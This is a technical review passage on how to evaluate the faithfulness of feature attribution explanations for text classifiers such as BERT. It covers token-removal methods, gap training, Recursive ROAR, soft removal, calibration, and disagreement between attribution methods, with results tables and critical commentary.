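Sara Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that, for image classifiers, a fall in performance could reflect either lost information or the shift away from the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument is too weak. They write that for one trained network the cause of the fall is clear, because replacing words changed the output. If the altered text had been familiar, the network would have been trained on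 different data and would be a different network.

Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to tell them how the network learned to treat words as evidence. In their example, a BERT classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To measure a word's importance, one replaces it with the mask token, the placeholder that BERT uses in pre-training. Every input is one word, so this always leaves a lone mask token, which the task's training data never contained. If the classifier gives "dull" a score of 0.95 for "negative" and the lone mask token 0.9, the importance of "dull" is 0.05. If the mask token gets 0.1, the importance is 0.85. The mask token's score depends largely on the random initial weights and the designer's settings. They call such explanations socially misaligned, and the same reasoning applies to the grades.

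### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues measured how badly different kinds of removal disturb a network. They trained BERT and RoBERTa (a similar network with more pre-training) on SNLI sentence pairs and SST-2 film-review sentences, with ten random seeds each. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways:

- **Attention mask:** the network's other positions cannot take in any information from the removed token.
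- **Mask token:** the placeholder takes the token's place.
- **Slicing out:** the token disappears and the text becomes shorter.
- **Zero vector:** an embedding of zeros takes the token's place.
- **Marginalising:** a language model proposes words for the gap, and the classifier's outputs are averaged over the proposals.

Every method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy must come from how the tokens were removed. The attention mask and the mask token did best. The largest gap between the better of the two and the third-best option ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 points across networks and datasets. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. Many implementations delete words by slicing them out, which was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask with RoBERTa on SST-2.

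Marginalising produces the most natural-looking texts, but its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best option. Accuracy may be an unfair measure, since a language model that fills a gap with "wonderful" adds false evidence to a text that would otherwise only lack some. Researchers who now use large language models as classifiers also have to choose between deletion and a placeholder.

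### Training on texts with gaps

To make the altered texts familiar to the model, Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This method, which they call Counterfactual Training, lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets but raised accuracy on texts with gaps by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the kinds of removal almost disappeared.

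They then compared explanation methods on BERT classifiers with and without this training, allowing each method about 1,000 passes through the network per explanation. The strongest was their own Parallel Local Search (PLS), which runs ten searches in parallel. Each search starts from a random set of words of the permitted size, tries neighbouring sets it has not tried before, and moves to one only if the grade improves. A simpler competitor, random search, draws random sets and keeps the one with the best grade. The table gives the results for the gap-trained classifiers, in percentage points. Comprehensiveness is averaged over removing 5% to 50% of the tokens, and sufficiency over keeping the same shares.

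| Dataset | Grade | LIME | Integrated gradients | Random search | PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 75.3 | 43.2 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 27.1 | 32.9 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| BoolQ | Comprehensiveness | 36.3 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 47.8 |
| | Sufficiency | −1.6 | 9.1 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | Comprehensiveness | 34.0 | 20.9 | 26.5 | 38.7 |
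| | Sufficiency | −14.9 | −3.0 | −12.7 | −20.3 |
| FEVER | Comprehensiveness | 22.1 | 13.7 | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.4 | 5.0 | −1.2 | −3.7 |
| MultiRC | Comprehensiveness | 28.6 | 11.8 | 22.2 | 27.0 |
| | Sufficiency | −5.9 | 4.7 | −6.0 | −9.8 |

PLS has the best score everywhere except on comprehensiveness for MultiRC, where LIME is 1.6 points ahead. LIME beats integrated gradients on both metrics for all five datasets, and on the ordinary classifiers too. Random search beats LIME on sufficiency in nine of the ten comparisons across ordinary and gap-trained classifiers.

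These results are weaker evidence of faithfulness than the margins suggest. PLS and random search compute the metric they are evaluated on for hundreds of candidate rationales and keep the best one, so a good score shows that the search worked, not that the words are the classifier's reasons. They also search separately for each metric and each rationale length, and return sets of words instead of a score per word.

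Integrated gradients were also at a disadvantage. Hase and colleagues used the mask token as the baseline, which suits BERT, but they explained the probability instead of the raw class score. On one of the shortcut tasks of Bastings and colleagues, explaining the probability did much worse. Plain gradients did much worse than everything else, but Hase and colleagues summed the signed components, a version that also failed on BERT in the shortcut tests.

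Gap training changed the scores a great deal. With random search on BoolQ, comprehensiveness was 55.8 for the ordinary classifiers and 31.6 for the gap-trained ones. Hase and colleagues explain that when the altered text is unfamiliar to the model, it is easier to find words whose removal pushes the probability to an extreme. That probably accounts for part of the difference, but a model trained on incomplete text may also have learned to use whatever evidence remains, in which case the lower comprehensiveness would correctly reflect its behaviour.

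Some rankings also changed. On SNLI, Anchors, which looks for a small set of words that almost always preserves the prediction, had better sufficiency than LIME on the ordinary classifiers (11.9 against 20.0) but worse sufficiency on the gap-trained ones (31.0 against 27.1).

### Masking, retraining and masking again

Hooker and colleagues had proposed another remedy, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which trains a new classifier on the altered inputs after each round of removal. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted ROAR to text and fixed a flaw that appears when several words carry the same information. In "a dull and lifeless film", a method may rank "dull" first and "lifeless" near the bottom because the original classifier needed only one of them. When ROAR masks "dull", the new classifier learns to use "lifeless". Performance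 stays high, and one cannot tell whether the method failed or the text contained another cue.

Their version, Recursive ROAR, computes the scores again after each round:

1. Train a classifier on the complete texts and measure its performance.
2. Score the words of every text and replace the top 10% with the mask token.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Score the remaining words with the new classifier, mask another 10%, and continue until no words are left.
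5. Repeat the procedure with random words and compare the two performance curves.

In the example, the second classifier relies on "lifeless", so a faithful method ranks that word first in the second round. On artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same information, the recursive version matched the best possible order of removal, while ordinary ROAR did not.

The summary score is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, as a share of the largest area available:

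$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \bigl(b(r)-p(r)\bigr)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \bigl(b(r)-b(1)\bigr)\,dr}$$

Here $r$ is the share of masked words, $p(r)$ is performance with the method's masks and $b(r)$ is performance with random masks. A score of 0% means the method is no better than chance. A perfect ranking would score somewhat less than 100%, because both curves start from the same unmasked performance and the first measurement with masking is at 10% of the words. If the random curve fell in a straight line, the highest possible score would be about 90%.

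Madsen and colleagues used RoBERTa and the BiLSTM with attention from Jain and Wallace's experiments, with five random seeds each. The datasets also come from those experiments and include the hospital records for diabetes and anemia. The three bAbI datasets are artificial stories with questions that require one, two or three sentences of the story to answer. The table gives RACU in percent. "Gradient" is the L2 norm of the gradient, and integrated gradients use 50 steps and a zero baseline. RoBERTa has no attention column because there is no single agreed way to score a word from its many attention heads.

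| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: input × gradient | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: input × gradient | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | **7.6** | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | **18.2** | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | **66.5** | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | **57.9** | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | **32.5** | 25.4 | 16.9 | **35.1** |
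| SNLI | **36.5** | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | **56.7** |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | **37.8** | 26.1 | 18.6 | **32.9** |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | **71.2** | 59.1 | **64.2** | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | **75.4** | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | **57.8** | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | **77.7** | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | **34.0** | 22.4 | −27.9 |

With both networks, integrated gradients are best for sentiment and worst on all three bAbI tasks. The plain gradient has the highest score on five of the eight datasets with RoBERTa and on none with the LSTM. On SNLI, integrated gradients rank last with the LSTM and first with RoBERTa. Only two orderings hold on all eight datasets. Attention scores higher than the plain gradient with the LSTM, and the plain gradient scores higher than input times gradient with RoBERTa.

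Attention does much better under Recursive ROAR than in the earlier erasure tests and leads on five datasets with the LSTM. The results do not strictly contradict each other, since Serrano and Smith removed hidden states from a fixed network, while Recursive ROAR removes words and trains a new one. But the 2019 papers are not enough to rule out attention for a recurrent classifier. Integrated gradients took about two thirds of the study's computing time, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that they are rarely worth it.

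Several details make the individual scores less firm than the table suggests:

- **Small ranges.** On SNLI, the study masks only the first sentence of each pair. With that sentence completely masked, the LSTM's performance is still 67%, down from 78%, because the second sentence alone is a good predictor. A score of −13.9 there amounts to a difference of at most 1.5 points on average.
- **Leaked labels.** The methods explain the correct label, so the masks can give it away. If a method masks "and" only in positive reviews, any remaining "and" tells the next classifier that the review is negative. RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 rises at one stage of masking, which may be why integrated gradients score −27.9. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look worse than it is but never better.
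- **The size of the steps.** With RoBERTa and the plain gradient on bAbI-3, masking 10% of the words at once (about 30) left performance at 65%, while masking ten words one at a time brought it down to 30%.

The step size may even reverse the ranking of methods. Madsen and colleagues repeated the experiment, removing one word per round for up to ten words. They report that integrated gradients was the worst method for the LSTM on IMDB and among the best on the bAbI tasks, the reverse of the results in the table. They still say that the conclusions are the same, and the general conclusion that faithfulness depends on the task and model does hold. But the table may be a poor guide to short rationales, for which the first few words matter most.

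### One network that accepts any mask

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) replaces the chain of retrained classifiers with a single one. Half of the texts in each training batch stay complete, and each of the others loses a random share of its words, from 0% to 100%. This is close to Counterfactual Training but covers every share instead of four, which suits a test that masks a text in steps until no words are left.

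On 16 datasets, this training did not reduce RoBERTa's performance on complete texts, although it took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to converge on two bAbI tasks. On completely masked texts, ordinary classifiers did worse than always guessing the same class, clear evidence that the masks themselves disturb them, but the mask-trained classifiers did not. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also ran a statistical test that compares a network's internal activations on masked test texts with those on validation texts. Only the mask-trained classifiers passed consistently. A pass means the test found no sign of unfamiliar input, which doesn't prove that the input is familiar.

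The grading follows the recursive procedure without retraining. The next table shows how many points, on average, RoBERTa's performance falls below the random curve. Leave-one-out is occlusion with the mask token. Beam search looks for the order of masking that lowers performance fastest. Absolute scores discard the sign.

| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
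| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Gradient, L2 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Input × gradient, absolute | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Input × gradient, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar conclude that methods based on masking are consistently the most faithful. That fits SST-2, but on bAbI-2, leave-one-out is level with integrated gradients in both the signed and absolute versions. The gap between signed and absolute scores is larger than most gaps between methods. Signed methods have an advantage in this test because masking only the words that support a label can push the classifier to the opposite label. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar leave it to the reader to decide whether the comparison is fair.

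In the Copenhagen study, which used a BERT without mask training, occlusion was barely better than random on faithfulness for e-SNLI. Its strong result here supports the view that unfamiliar input had hurt its performance. But the two studies differ in other ways, and no experiment compares the same classifier with and without mask training, because Madsen, Reddy and Chandar consider the faithfulness score invalid without it.

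They find it curious that input times gradient does poorly, since integrated gradients also multiply a gradient by the input. The reason may be that RoBERTa, like BERT, normalises its input embeddings. The normalisation makes the score of a word's embedding and the score of the position vector added to it sum to zero, so input times gradient for a word is just the position vector's score with the sign reversed. Integrated gradients shrink the word's embedding to zero but leave the position vector in place, so the points on the path still differ after normalisation and the scores carry information about the word.

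### Whose reasons does the grade describe?

Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar input, but the new classifier is not the one the user wanted to explain. Suppose the original classifier uses "dull" and ignores "lifeless". Once the first round removes "dull", the retrained classifier has to use "lifeless", and its performance shows that the data contained a second cue, not that the original relied on it. Recomputing the scores each round keeps them matched to the current classifier, but from the second round on they no longer explain the original.

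Madsen and colleagues accept this in their retraining study. They say that Recursive ROAR evaluates a method for an architecture and a task, and that the spread over random seeds indicates what to expect from any one trained classifier. Their main finding undermines this defence. Methods rank differently across classifiers, so a ranking from retrained networks is weak evidence about a particular network already in use. The spread is also wide in places, running from about −77 to −10 for integrated gradients with RoBERTa on bAbI-3.

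A classifier trained on gaps from the start escapes the objection only if the user deploys it, because the test then runs on the same network that makes the predictions. The test can also grade a single explanation for a single text, which retraining can't do. But grades for a gap-trained network do not transfer to an ordinary one, as the reversal between LIME and Anchors on SNLI shows. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar acknowledge that their approach is not post-hoc, since the developer has to plan for it before training. Anyone who already has an ordinary classifier must choose between grading it on unfamiliar texts and replacing it.

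### Removing part of a word

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, leave the classifier alone and soften the removal. Deletion treats every word in a rationale alike, whatever its score. They instead set random components of each word's embedding to zero, in proportion to the score $a_i$:

$$e_i' = e_i \odot m_i, \qquad m_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

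The vector $m_i$ has a 1 for each embedding component that is kept and a 0 for each that is removed. For soft sufficiency, $q_i = a_i$, so a word with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its embedding. For soft comprehensiveness, $q_i = 1 - a_i$, so the same word keeps about 20%. Both metrics use every word, so they don't require choosing a rationale length.

To compare these grades with the usual ones, they used diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a grade rates a real method's scores above random scores for the same text. They tested attention, scaled attention, input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on four datasets. Average diagnosticity was 0.529 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.394 for ordinary comprehensiveness. It was 0.462 for soft sufficiency and 0.349 for ordinary sufficiency. The soft versions did better for all five methods but not on all datasets. Ordinary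 comprehensiveness did better on MultiRC (0.434 against 0.406), and ordinary sufficiency did better on a set of news articles (0.385 against 0.294).

Three of the four averages are below 0.5, so those grades rated the real methods as more faithful than random scores less than half of the time. Diagnosticity is based on the assumption that real methods are more faithful than chance, so a grade gets a lower diagnosticity whenever it does not rate them higher. But some of these methods may have been no better than chance on these classifiers, in which case a grade with a low diagnosticity would be correct.

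Unlike the ordinary grades, soft removal does not control how much text is removed. Two rationales of the same length remove the same number of words, but two sets of soft scores can remove very different amounts of text. For one news article, ordinary comprehensiveness was almost the same for integrated gradients (0.186) and random scores (0.194), while soft comprehensiveness was 0.997 for integrated gradients and 0.003 for random scores. This contrast could reflect the size of the scores as much as their order. Embeddings with most of their components at zero also did not occur in the classifier's training. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses both the ordinary and soft grades and divides each by its value for random scores, so a result above 1 is better than chance.

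### Correcting the output instead of the network

Another possible fix is to correct the classifier's answers on broken texts. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study the tendency of a classifier to drift towards particular classes when part of its input is missing. They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on altered inputs, $P'$, and on complete ones, $P$:

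$$\text{bias} = \sum_c P'(c)\,\ln\frac{P'(c)}{P(c)}$$

A classifier that labels 50% of complete reviews negative, but 80% of the same reviews once words are removed, has a bias of about 0.19. LIME and Shapley values are computed by running the classifier on texts with missing words, so this shift affects their attribution scores as well as the grades the rationales receive.

Their correction, MCal, freezes the network and fits a small linear layer on its raw class scores $z$:

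$$z' = Wz + b$$

$W$ and $b$ are fitted so that the prediction on an altered input matches the prediction on the complete one, with a separate correction for each share of missing input. With two classes, each correction has six parameters. The fitting problem is convex, so any solution the optimiser reaches is the best fit to the data.

The experiments cover medical images, tables and two sets of medical exam questions. For the questions, the classifier was Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, and Sridhar and colleagues removed words by replacing them with a made-up string. Retraining on altered inputs left a bias of 0.170 and 0.152 on the two sets of questions, compared with 0.0007 to 0.027 on the images and about 0.006 on the tables. Retraining, which Hooker and colleagues proposed for images, therefore worked less well on language in this comparison. Overall, MCal often did better than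 retraining, without reducing accuracy.

The evidence that MCal improves explanations comes only from brain scans, where LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency after the correction. Part of that gain follows from the method itself, because MCal is trained to make predictions on incomplete input match the original prediction, and a low sufficiency score means that they match. For text classifiers, the study shows that the bias exists and that a lightweight correction can reduce it, but not that LIME or SHAP then picks better words.

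## Methods that pick different words, and choosing a method for each input

Deletion scores all depend on how a classifier responds to text with words removed. Comparing attribution methods with each other seems to avoid that problem. If two methods that work differently pick the same words, those words probably matter, and a method that disagrees with all the others is probably at fault. Jain and Wallace reasoned this way in 2019 when they treated the weak correlation between attention and gradients as evidence against attention. Other researchers have since cited stronger correlations as evidence that a new form of attention is more faithful.

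### Rank correlations between methods

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, which extends their 2021 workshop paper *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) checked whether established methods pass this test themselves. They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values, Grad-SHAP (which builds on integrated gradients) and Deep-SHAP (which builds on DeepLIFT).

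The two classifiers were the BiLSTM from Jain and Wallace's experiments and DistilBERT. Because DistilBERT has attention weights in every layer, the study used attention rollout, which follows the weights through all the layers to estimate how much of each token reaches the start marker. The study trained three copies of each classifier per dataset, ranked all the tokens of 500 test texts with every method, and computed Kendall's tau for each pair of methods.

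SST-2 and IMDb contain single film-review texts, and the other three datasets contain pairs of texts. MNLI has the same task as SNLI, and the Quora task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. The table gives the average tau for three pairs of methods, where IG is integrated gradients.

| Dataset | LSTM: attention and IG | LSTM: LIME and IG | LSTM: DeepLIFT and IG | DistilBERT: attention and IG | DistilBERT: LIME and IG | DistilBERT: DeepLIFT and IG |
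|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| IMDb | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| MNLI | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Quora | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| SNLI | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

With the LSTM, the methods other than attention agree well on sentiment and much less on pairs of texts, while with DistilBERT they agree little on any task. *Order in the Court* reports an average tau among these five methods of 0.43 with the LSTM and 0.11 with DistilBERT, excluding the two pairs of methods that are similar by design. At a tau of 0.11, two methods put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both estimate Shapley values, have a tau of only 0.04 to 0.18 with DistilBERT.

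Attention's average tau with the other methods is 0.18 for the LSTM and 0.17 for DistilBERT. On DistilBERT, the other methods agree with attention slightly more than with each other. Judging methods by agreement would make attention the best choice for DistilBERT and the worst for the LSTM.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Neely and colleagues give three reasons to stop judging attention by its agreement with other methods. The first is that the established methods don't agree with each other, as the table shows, so there is no common standard for attention to meet.

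The second is that Kendall's tau can be low when two explanations look much the same to a reader. For one film-review sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average tau between them was 0.01. If two methods rank the same two words first and second in a 20-word sentence but order the other 18 at random, their two-word rationales are identical, yet tau is only about 0.19 on average (37/190). The rankings agree on the 37 word pairs that include a top word, but agreements and disagreements among the other 153 pairs cancel out on average.

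Their third reason is that agreement assumes a single ideal ranking. If two words in a sentence pair contradict each other, it isn't clear which should rank higher. Several rankings may be equally faithful, since each captures only part of what the classifier does. For example, occlusion and Shapley values score the adjectives in "a dull and lifeless film" differently, and each method's scores are correct by its own definition.

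The DistilBERT results could also mean that some of the methods don't work on that network. When Mariotti and colleagues tested DistilBERT on mosaics, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP were at chance, while LIME and integrated gradients did well. LIME and integrated gradients also have the highest tau of any pair of unrelated methods in the DistilBERT results, 0.29 on SST-2. The settings may also matter. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline for integrated gradients, and this baseline did very badly when Bastings and colleagues tried it on BERT with planted tokens.

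Two methods can also agree because they share an error. In the same tests on BERT, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same low precision on every task, so a user who ran only these two would have seen two poor methods agree.

*Order in the Court*, the earlier version of the study, recommends diagnostic tests like the ones from the Copenhagen study. The 2022 version instead suggests trying several methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside diagnostic tests. That check measures plausibility, so the earlier advice is better for anyone who wants a faithful rationale.

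### Disagreement among the top words

Most readers of a rationale never see how a method ranked the less important words. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who work with explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 have often seen the methods disagree. Of the 25, 21 considered the set of top features the most critical information, and 24 thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

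Krishna and colleagues used these interviews to derive measures that compare only the $k$ highest-scored features from each method. Feature agreement is the share of the $k$ features that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared features with the same rank in both lists, and sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign.

Their text experiment used an LSTM that sorts AG News articles into four topics. They set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average text length, and compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement was higher, for example 0.61 between plain gradients and gradient times input.

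For comparison, two random choices of 11 words from a 44-word text would have an average feature agreement of 0.25 and an average rank agreement of about 0.02. Rank agreement is very strict. If two methods choose the same 11 words, but one puts the other's first word last and moves the rest up one place, their rank agreement is 0. A rank agreement below 0.1 is therefore weak evidence of how different the highlighted words would look. A feature agreement of 0.61 is more informative, since it means that about four of the 11 words differ.

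The gradient methods agreed more with each other than with LIME or KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP agreed least with the other methods. Its rank correlations were 0.2 to 0.4, while LIME's were 0.4 to 0.6. KernelSHAP and LIME fit the same kind of regression, and their feature agreement was 0.95 on images, where the features were a limited number of regions. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement gets worse as the number of features increases, which would make long texts especially difficult.

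They also showed 25 people who work in machine learning pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The explanations were for a model that predicts criminal reoffending from seven features, so the task was simpler than reading a rationale for a text. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When KernelSHAP was one of the two conflicting methods, they chose it 66.7% of the time, but this is not evidence that it was right.

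### How much depends on the number of words

Any study that compares the top $k$ words has to choose $k$, and the choice affects the result. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, let the number of words vary with the text and the method. They trained DistilBERT on e-SNLI and compared six methods: LIME, Partition SHAP (a variant of SHAP that handles tokens in groups), and the gradient and integrated gradients, each with and without a final multiplication by the input.

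For two methods whose top words form the sets $A$ and $B$, their measure of agreement comes to

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}\right)$$

The fraction is the Jaccard similarity, the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. If one method picks "dull" and "lifeless" and the other picks "dull" and "film", they share one of three distinct words, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.33 and the agreement is 0.67. The lowest possible agreement is 0.5, not 0, so the published figures make the methods seem to agree more than they do.

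Their rule selects peaks, which are words that score higher than both neighbours and higher than the average for the text. For "a dull and lifeless film" with scores of 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0, the average is 0.08, and the rule keeps "dull" and "lifeless". The user doesn't have to set $k$. But the rule can never keep two neighbouring words, such as both words of "not good". Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that isolated words may not match the way people group words into phrases.

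With a fixed $k$, LIME and Partition SHAP agreed most, especially when $k$ was small, and every pair that included gradient times input or integrated gradients was in the group with the lowest agreement. Krishna and colleagues found the opposite, with the gradient methods agreeing most with one another. The two studies used different classifiers and versions of SHAP, so there is no reason to expect the same result.

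The peak rule mainly raised agreement for the two methods that agreed least with the others. For gradient times input, agreement rose by 0.10 compared with a fixed $k$ of 1, but by only 0.02 compared with a $k$ of 4, the average number of words annotators marked in this dataset. For integrated gradients, the largest gain was 0.04, at a $k$ of 2. Neither method's agreement improved when $k$ was above 5. Fixing $k$ therefore explains little of the disagreement unless the value is far too low.

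Even the small gains may come partly from longer rationales, since larger sets of words overlap more by chance. The rule kept an average of 7.3 words for integrated gradients and 4.5 for Partition SHAP. The same researchers later tested for chance agreement by shuffling each method's scores within a text and measuring how well the shuffled scores agreed with the originals. With the 2023 rule, integrated gradients agreed slightly more with their own shuffled scores (0.60) than with the other methods (0.58 to 0.59).

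That test comes from Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*. They propose a better threshold, the average of only the positive scores. With it, the six methods keep 3.3 to 4.6 words, close to the annotators' average. Every method then also agrees with the others more than with its own shuffled scores.

### Different words in the same phrase

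The 2024 study also looked at which kinds of words the methods pick. With $k = 4$, about 10% of the top tokens for gradient times input and both versions of integrated gradients were punctuation marks. Nearly every text in e-SNLI has two sentences that both end in a full stop, so the full stops are unlikely to help the classifier. The plain gradient, LIME and Partition SHAP picked kinds of words closer to those the annotators picked.

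The differences could be systematic within short phrases. Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 phrases of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", that the methods had highlighted in some way. The plain gradient picked the noun in 1,951 of them, and gradient times input picked the determiner in 899 of those. A word-by-word comparison counts these 899 cases as disagreements, although both methods point to the same phrase.

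They therefore divided each text into phrases with a parser and counted a phrase as chosen if it contained at least one top word. Average agreement with the peak rule was 0.69 for phrases and 0.61 for words. They estimated chance agreement by choosing 23% of the phrases and 16% of the words at random, the shares that a fixed $k$ of 4 would highlight. This gave 0.57 for phrases and 0.54 for words, so by this estimate phrases improve on chance by 0.12 and words by 0.07.

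Those chance levels are too low for the peak rule, which often keeps more than four words. The shuffled scores are a better baseline, and they agree with the originals at an average of about 0.66 for phrases and 0.58 for words. Agreement exceeds these levels by only about 0.03 for both phrases and words. Phrases give higher agreement largely because a text has fewer of them. The example of "the ships" still shows that some disagreements are trivial, but this evidence doesn't show that most are.

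Phrases are also a risky unit for some tasks. Kamp and colleagues point out that choosing a modifier instead of the main word can matter a lot outside e-SNLI. If a review calls a film "not good", one method may pick "not" and another "good", and a reader would draw opposite conclusions from the two rationales.

They disagree with Neely and colleagues about how much weight to give agreement between methods. They argue that a result is more likely to be correct when different methods reach it, so a method that disagrees with the majority is more likely to be unfaithful. They therefore suspect that gradient times input and integrated gradients are unfaithful. The tests with planted tokens support this for gradient times input on BERT, and the same cause probably applies to DistilBERT, which also normalises its embeddings. But a majority can consist of related methods. LIME and Partition SHAP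 both score words by removing some of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods. Kamp and colleagues give a similar warning.

### The same method after a change of seed

Two networks that differ only in their random seed usually make nearly the same predictions. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested whether such networks also get the same explanations. They trained classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller versions of both on four datasets: financial headlines, SST-2, IMDb and short biographies labelled by profession. They retrained each one with a different seed for the layers on top of the pre-trained encoder, then compared the top 25% of tokens for each text that both networks gave the same label.

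For a text of 20 tokens, the top 25% is five tokens. The Jaccard similarity of two such sets is 0.67 if they share four tokens and 0.43 if they share three, while two random sets would average about 0.15. The table gives averages over all 16 combinations of encoder and dataset. The last column is the share of tokens one has to replace, highest-scored first, before the predicted label changes, so lower is better. With random scores, the share is 62%. All three gradient methods use the L2 norm.

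| Method | Overlap between two seeds (Jaccard) | Overlap with the network with random top layers | Share of tokens replaced before the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 | 48% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 | 47% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 | 44% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 | 27% |

Changing the seed replaced roughly one in five of the top tokens for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP, and more than one in four for integrated gradients. For integrated gradients, the overlap in top tokens between seeds ranged from 0.35 with RoBERTa on the financial headlines to 0.82 with the smaller version of BERT on IMDb.

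These overlaps are much larger than those between different methods. An agreement of 0.61 in the 2024 study of phrases corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of 0.22. The comparison is rough because the texts, classifiers and rationale lengths differ, but it suggests that switching methods will usually change more words in the rationale than retraining the classifier.

Zafar and colleagues count the changes as a failure of the methods, reasoning that two networks with identical predictions are functionally equivalent and should have identical explanations. But the networks agree only on the predicted labels, and only for most test texts. One could rely on "dull" and the other on "lifeless", and both would call "a dull and lifeless film" negative. A faithful method would have to return different words for the two networks. When the plain gradient or integrated gradients give different scores,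 the networks compute different functions. Zafar and colleagues themselves mention redundant evidence as a possible cause.

The second column shows a more serious problem. For the plain gradient, the overlap between two trained networks was no larger than the overlap between a trained network and an "untrained" one. The "untrained" network kept the trained network's encoder, and only the layers above it were randomised. The plain gradient's ranking must then come mostly from the encoder, whatever the layers above it do with the output. Only KernelSHAP's overlap clearly dropped, from 0.65 between trained networks to 0.29 between a trained and an "untrained" one.

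Stability across seeds also doesn't measure quality. A method that ranked words alphabetically would have an overlap of 1. In the table, the plain gradient has the most stable rationales but the worst of the four scores in the last column. KernelSHAP has the best score there, though it probably benefits because it also replaces tokens.

Results are also more stable for longer units of text. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) scores whole sentences instead of tokens. Two networks with different seeds usually agreed more on the top sentences than on the top tokens. SHAP's results also varied less between runs on the same network for sentences than for tokens, and this variation is unrelated to training. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) repeats the seed test on ten BERT models that differ only in their random initial weights. It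 reports more consistent rankings for ALTI, a method based on how the network's layers mix information between tokens, than for gradient methods.

### Choosing the method separately for each text

If no method is best everywhere, a user could choose a new one for each text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, propose a rule for doing this automatically:

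1. Score the words of the text with every available method.
2. Cut a rationale of the same length from each set of scores.
3. Mask each rationale in turn and run the classifier on what remains.
4. Keep the rationale whose masking changes the classifier's output the most.

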